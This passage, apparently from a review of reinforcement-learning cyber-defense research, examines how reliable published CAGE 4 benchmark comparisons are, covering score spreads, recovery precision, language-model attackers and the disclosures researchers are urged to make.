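The paper's example is NASimEmu, which gives a simulator and an emulated network the same interface, so developers can run an attack in both and compare the results. Such a test could have revealed that some CAGE 2 machines resisted exploits that should have worked on them. It would have revealed the penalty for discarded Restore commands only if someone had thought to send a second command while the first was still running.

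Hicks and colleagues also advise developers to start with the smallest problem that preserves the important decisions, and to add realism once that version works. A predictable attacker helps at this stage by making errors easier to trace. They warn against custom simulators of medium realism, which can be complicated enough to hide mistakes but not accurate enough to match a real network.

The paper recommends modeling how long actions take, which CAGE 4 does. It also recommends preventing agents from choosing actions that can't work and ensuring that they can observe the effects of the actions they choose. CAGE 4's documented observation does neither for a busy agent. The guidelines are mainly for simulators with a single defender, but this advice applies just as well to a team.

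The paper recommends evaluating agents on more than their average reward. Researchers should also record how often red attacks, which machines it reaches and where blue acts, taking this data from the simulator's underlying state. An agent trained on a faulty reward will still score well on it, so the score won't reveal the fault. CAGE 4's standard records do not contain enough information to follow this advice.

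The workshop paper does not discuss when to freeze a simulator or how to number its versions. It also presents no experiment showing that developers who follow its guidelines release fewer faults. Checking a simulator against real software has limits too. The test network can have faults of its own, so when the two disagree, researchers still have to find out which is wrong.

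## Which published comparisons can be relied on?

The most reliable comparisons show a large gap between defenders or attackers that one team tested in the same way. Small gaps between scores from different papers are much less reliable, and a ranking against one attacker may not hold against another. Much of the evidence comes from Rice and colleagues, who examined five sets of CAGE 4 results: the final leaderboard and the tables in four papers from 2026. They looked for four facts in each:

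- which code and trained weights the team ran
- how the policy chose its actions, over how many episodes, and what any reported spread measures
- what counted as success, and on which scenario
- which attacker the defenders faced

None of the five papers gives all four facts. When one is missing, readers may not be able to tell whether two scores measure the same thing, although the results could still be correct.

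### What the five tables compare

Two of the papers introduce defenders. *ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph-based defender with tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in a learned model of the network. *HC-MARL* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2026) organizes a team of defenders into a chain of command.

The other two papers are about attackers. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to plan attacks and uses a second model to turn the plans into programs. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers built from language models with attackers that learn by trial and error.

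| Table | What it compares | Main facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 14 competition entries | Weights and code for the top four, seeds, how policies chose their actions |
| Trident | Six attackers against four CAGE 4 defenders | Which retrained KEEP weights produced the scores |
| ACDZero | ACDZero, KEEP and two simpler learned defenders | Whether the team ran KEEP, what counts as a correct recovery |
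| HC-MARL | Two new teams and several published scores | Public code, whether the scores include the Restore charge |
| Language-model and learned attackers | Six attackers against an H-MARL defender | Which H-MARL weights, seeds, how the policy chose its actions |

Neither of the usual baselines, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, has the best published score. H-MARL Expert came out after the competition, where its score would have placed third. ACDZero's reported score of −150.03 is better than KEEP's but about 20 points worse than H-MARL Expert's, which Li and colleagues leave out of their table.

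### Three different spreads for KEEP

Three of the four papers report how much KEEP's score varies, and their figures differ widely. Li and colleagues give a standard deviation of 21.07 over 100 episodes. According to Rice and colleagues, the journal version of *HC-MARL* gives 84, a figure that the competition organizers had published without saying what it measured. Masukawa and colleagues give 1.42 for a version of KEEP they retrained.

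Masukawa and colleagues ran three tests of 500 episodes each. The smallest figure, 1.42, is the standard deviation of the three averages. It is small because averages vary much less than single episodes do.

KEEP's reported standard deviation of 21.07 is harder to explain. In four runs of the released KEEP weights, each of 100 episodes, Rice and colleagues found standard deviations between episodes of 49 to 83. A value of 21 would be normal for averages of about nine episodes, but not for single episodes. Li and colleagues treat ACDZero's slightly smaller figure, 19.85, as a sign of more consistent defense, but that conclusion is unsafe until someone explains KEEP's figure.

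Li and colleagues' average for KEEP, −193.68, also matches the leaderboard to the last digit. They may have copied it, but they also plot a training curve for this baseline that reaches −193.68 after about 40,000 episodes. A new training run would be very unlikely to match the leaderboard exactly, because KEEP's score depends a lot on luck in training.

The same two numbers appear a third time, in a test of what each part of ACDZero contributes. The version without tree search scores −193.68 with a standard deviation of 21.07, exactly the same as KEEP. The team may have reused the KEEP result instead of running this version. If so, the table compares two complete defenders and can't show how much of the gain came from tree search. Rice and colleagues had not asked Li and colleagues about the repeated numbers, so there may be an ordinary explanation.

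Masukawa and colleagues disclose that they retrained KEEP, and describe the official training settings. However, the KEEP weights in their repository record a larger network and different settings. The published score of −202.34 doesn't show whether those weights produced it, because it lies within the range Rice and colleagues obtained from the original weights. Rice and colleagues had not asked about this either.

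### A seven-agent team beside five-agent teams

The standard CAGE 4 scenario has five defending agents, one of which guards all three headquarters zones. In the *HC-MARL* preprint, Qu and colleagues use seven agents at the lowest level, one for each zone. This could be an advantage, because a single headquarters agent is busy for five steps whenever it restores a machine, whereas three agents can restore three machines at once.

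According to Rice and colleagues, the journal version lists these scores together:

| Defender | Score |
|---|---|
| HC-MARL, two levels | −131.6 |
| HC-MARL, three levels | −146.2 |
| ACDZero | −150.03 |
| H-MARL | −181.62 |

The last score is for H-MARL Meta, a variant that learns its high-level policy. H-MARL Expert, the variant that most other papers use, has a published score of −129.53, slightly better than both new teams' scores.

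The chain of command may not explain HC-MARL's results. Its agents also follow hand-written rules, such as using Remove or Restore as soon as they detect that an attacker controls a machine. Without these rules, the three-level team scored −388.5, about 242 points worse. The journal version doesn't report how much the chain of command adds on top of the rules.

A separate table in the journal version also shows about 232 Restores per episode. If the simulator had deducted a point for each, the score could not have been better than about −232, yet the three-level team reportedly scored −146.2. The reported scores may leave out the penalty, or the agents may have restored far fewer machines in the scored runs. Rice and colleagues had not asked Qu and colleagues which explanation was right.

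In their preprint, Qu and colleagues also do not say whether their test scores include the bonuses used in training. Agents could earn 0.2 points for successfully analyzing a machine, placing a decoy or removing an attacker, and 0.5 for first discovering a threat. If the scores include these bonuses, 200 of the 0.2-point actions could add 40 points before any weighting.

### Recovery precision

Some papers also report recovery precision, the share of a defender's recovery actions that hit a compromised machine:

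recovery precision = correct recoveries / all recoveries

The result depends on how researchers decide that a recovery was correct. They can check whether red was really on the machine, or whether the defender had seen an alert there since the last recovery. Two invented cases show how the answers can differ:

| What happened before the Restore | Judged by the true state | Judged by past alerts |
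|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user set off a false alarm 70 steps ago, and red was never there | Wrong | Correct |
| Red broke in without setting off an alert | Correct | Wrong |

Rice and colleagues applied both rules to the same KEEP Restores. They found that 45.6% were correct when judged by the true state just before each Restore finished, and 71.6% when judged by past alerts. Red was present on 18.9% of the machines that blue could restore, averaged over all steps, so KEEP did much better than chance.

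The alert-based figure is higher because old alerts stay on the list until blue uses Remove or Restore, even if they were false or red has since gone. In a related test against the standard attacker, 38% of machines had such an alert at a typical step, and red was present on only 28.5% of those. The alerts also missed about half of the machines that red held. The 71.6% figure may also be slightly too high, because the researchers' reconstruction sometimes counted the effects of KEEP's own last action as evidence.

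Precision also depends on which recovery actions are counted. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), who developed H-MARL, judge recoveries by the true state, count Remove and Restore together, and report 73% for H-MARL Expert. KEEP's figure falls to 33.3% when both actions are counted, because only 24.1% of its Removes hit a compromised machine. Comparing H-MARL's 73% with KEEP's alert-based 71.6% would wrongly suggest that the two are about equally precise.

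Li and colleagues report a precision of 61% for KEEP and 71% for ACDZero, but do not say how they judged a recovery. The 61% matches none of the figures above. Their table also lists a "recovery error" without defining it. This equals 100 minus the precision for three of the four defenders, but for ACDZero it is 32 instead of 29.

Neither version of recovery precision predicts the reward. For example, one variant of Rice and colleagues' supervisor script restored any machine red held and otherwise left KEEP in charge. By the true state, 65.2% of the combined team's Restores were correct, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone. Yet the team scored only about the same as KEEP when the script waited for idle agents. When the script didn't wait, the team scored 327 points lower than when it did, with the same precision.

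The alert-based measure did not distinguish the script from KEEP. At the steps where KEEP restored a machine while red held at least one, the script's preferred targets had a precision of 70.1%, about the same as KEEP's 71.6%.

Precision doesn't measure how many compromised machines the defender missed, how long red held them, what damage red did there, or how many points the defender lost by using Restore, all of which help determine the reward. Singh and colleagues proposed precision as an addition to the reward, and in their results one policy has higher precision than another but a lower reward.

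### Large gaps within one setup

Large differences between agents that faced the same test are the most trustworthy results. Shaikh and colleagues ran each attacker for 200 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the attacker disrupted at least one machine. In CAGE 4, the best learned attacker succeeded in 78.5% of episodes and the best language model in 18.0%. The standard error of that 60.5-point difference is about 4 points, so the missing seeds matter little. A different version of the H-MARL defender could still change both rates.

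The result shows which attacker more often disrupts something, but not which does more damage, because disrupting one machine once counts as much as disrupting many for hundreds of steps.

Smaller gaps in the same table are less reliable. Three learned attackers, which updated their plans on different schedules, succeeded in 68.5%, 72.0% and 78.5% of episodes. The top two are 6.5 points apart, with a standard error of about 4.3 points. Shaikh and colleagues also scrambled the plans and found that the attacker's action counts did not change. They concluded that the differences came from separately trained policies for carrying out actions, not from better planning.

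H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP against the standard attacker is also reliable, because repeated tests of both confirmed it. This applies only to the released weights, since nobody has retrained both methods enough times to compare the methods themselves. Most of the lead comes from the penalty for using Restore.

Another gap in ACDZero's table probably reflects a real difference. The two simpler defenders, which read the network as a fixed list of numbers, scored about −600, roughly 400 points below KEEP. That gap is about three times the spread that Rice and colleagues found between KEEP training runs.

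### Small gaps between papers

The published scores for HC-MARL's two-level team and H-MARL Expert are only two points apart. The HC-MARL score is an average of ten test runs. If those runs vary as much as KEEP's episodes, the score has a standard error of about 20 points. The scores therefore wouldn't show which team is better even if both had the same number of agents.

ACDZero's lead over KEEP is larger, at 43.65 points. Luck in the test episodes is unlikely to explain it, because the gap is about five times the standard error implied by KEEP's measured variation. But luck in training could explain it, and Li and colleagues do not say how many times they trained ACDZero. The result is fair evidence that one trained ACDZero policy did better than the KEEP entry, but weak evidence that tree search is the better method.

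The ACDZero paper reports a 29.2% improvement over KEEP, which also makes the gain look larger. That figure is roughly the gap between the two losses divided by ACDZero's own loss. Dividing by KEEP's loss, the usual way to measure a reduction, gives 22.5%.

### Rankings against new attackers

Masukawa and colleagues tested the same defenders against several attackers, and the defenders' ranking changed with the attacker. The table gives the mean scores for three of their four CAGE 4 defenders. In the "independent learners" team, each agent learns from its own observations.

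| Attacker | H-MARL Expert | Independent learners | Retrained KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −132.63 | −171.09 | −202.34 |
| Untrained language model | −598.09 | −435.84 | −498.74 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −271.88 | −262.13 | −311.11 |
| Trident's trained language model | −849.85 | −1,716.73 | −2,083.68 |

Of the three defenders, H-MARL Expert ranked first against the standard script and last against the untrained language model. Against the attackers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, the top two defenders were too close to rank.

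In the last two rows, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defender, so the scores don't come from a common test. A defender might look weak because its attacker happened to train well. A trained attacker also isn't always stronger than the standard script. The fourth defender, another version of H-MARL, scored −940.87 against the script but −314.52 against the attacker trained against it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

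Even so, the large losses in the bottom row show that all three defenders have serious weaknesses that the standard script doesn't expose. The headline figure, an average performance loss of 628%, is less informative because a defender that starts with a good score can have a larger percentage loss while losing fewer points. H-MARL Expert lost 717 points to Trident's attacker, or 541% of its original loss, while the other version of H-MARL lost 1,301 points, or only 138%.

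The best attacker also depends on the simulator. In Cyberwheel, the defender scored −66.35 against an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, lower than the 35.70 it scored against Trident's attacker.

Shaikh and colleagues found a clearer reversal on a 1,010-machine Cyberwheel network, where the best language model succeeded in 55% of episodes. The learned attackers never succeeded and almost never gained full control of a machine.

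### Readiness for real networks

None of the five tables includes a test on real software, so none can show that a defender is ready to protect a real network. Simulators also leave out many of the problems that appeared on the Swedish test network, such as failed commands and missing alerts.

Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless suggest from their results that a large company network would be most exposed to language-model attackers, and a smaller one to attackers that have practiced the whole attack. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Unlike the 100-machine network, the 1,010-machine one had no connections between its subnets. It also had a different trained defender and longer episodes. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal.

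Trident's results are also hard to apply to real networks. Its attackers trained against the same fixed defender they later faced in the test, and the researchers wrote separate instructions and log-reading rules for each simulator. This setup is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how likely a real attacker would be to find them.

### Five disclosures

Rice and colleagues ask researchers to state five things with every CAGE 4 score. The first four resemble what reinforcement-learning researchers already recommend, and the fifth is specific to simulators in which actions take time. Stating all five would let readers see when two scores are not comparable, but it would not correct for the differences.

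| What to state | A mistake it would prevent |
|---|---|
| The exact weights and code, and whether the weights are the released ones or a retrained version | Taking H-MARL Meta's −181.62 for the score of H-MARL Expert |
| Whether the policy samples its actions, the seeds, the number of episodes, and what the spread measures | Taking 21 points as KEEP's normal variation between episodes, when repeated tests gave 49 to 83 |
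| What counted as success, by what rule, and on which scenario | Ranking a seven-agent team against five-agent teams, or comparing recovery precisions that follow different rules |
| Which attacker the defender faced | Assuming that H-MARL Expert's lead over the other defenders holds against any attacker |
| Whether action counts include discarded actions, how many Restores the defender sent and completed, and whether the simulator charged for them | Describing KEEP as passive because the simulator records Sleep while its agents are busy |
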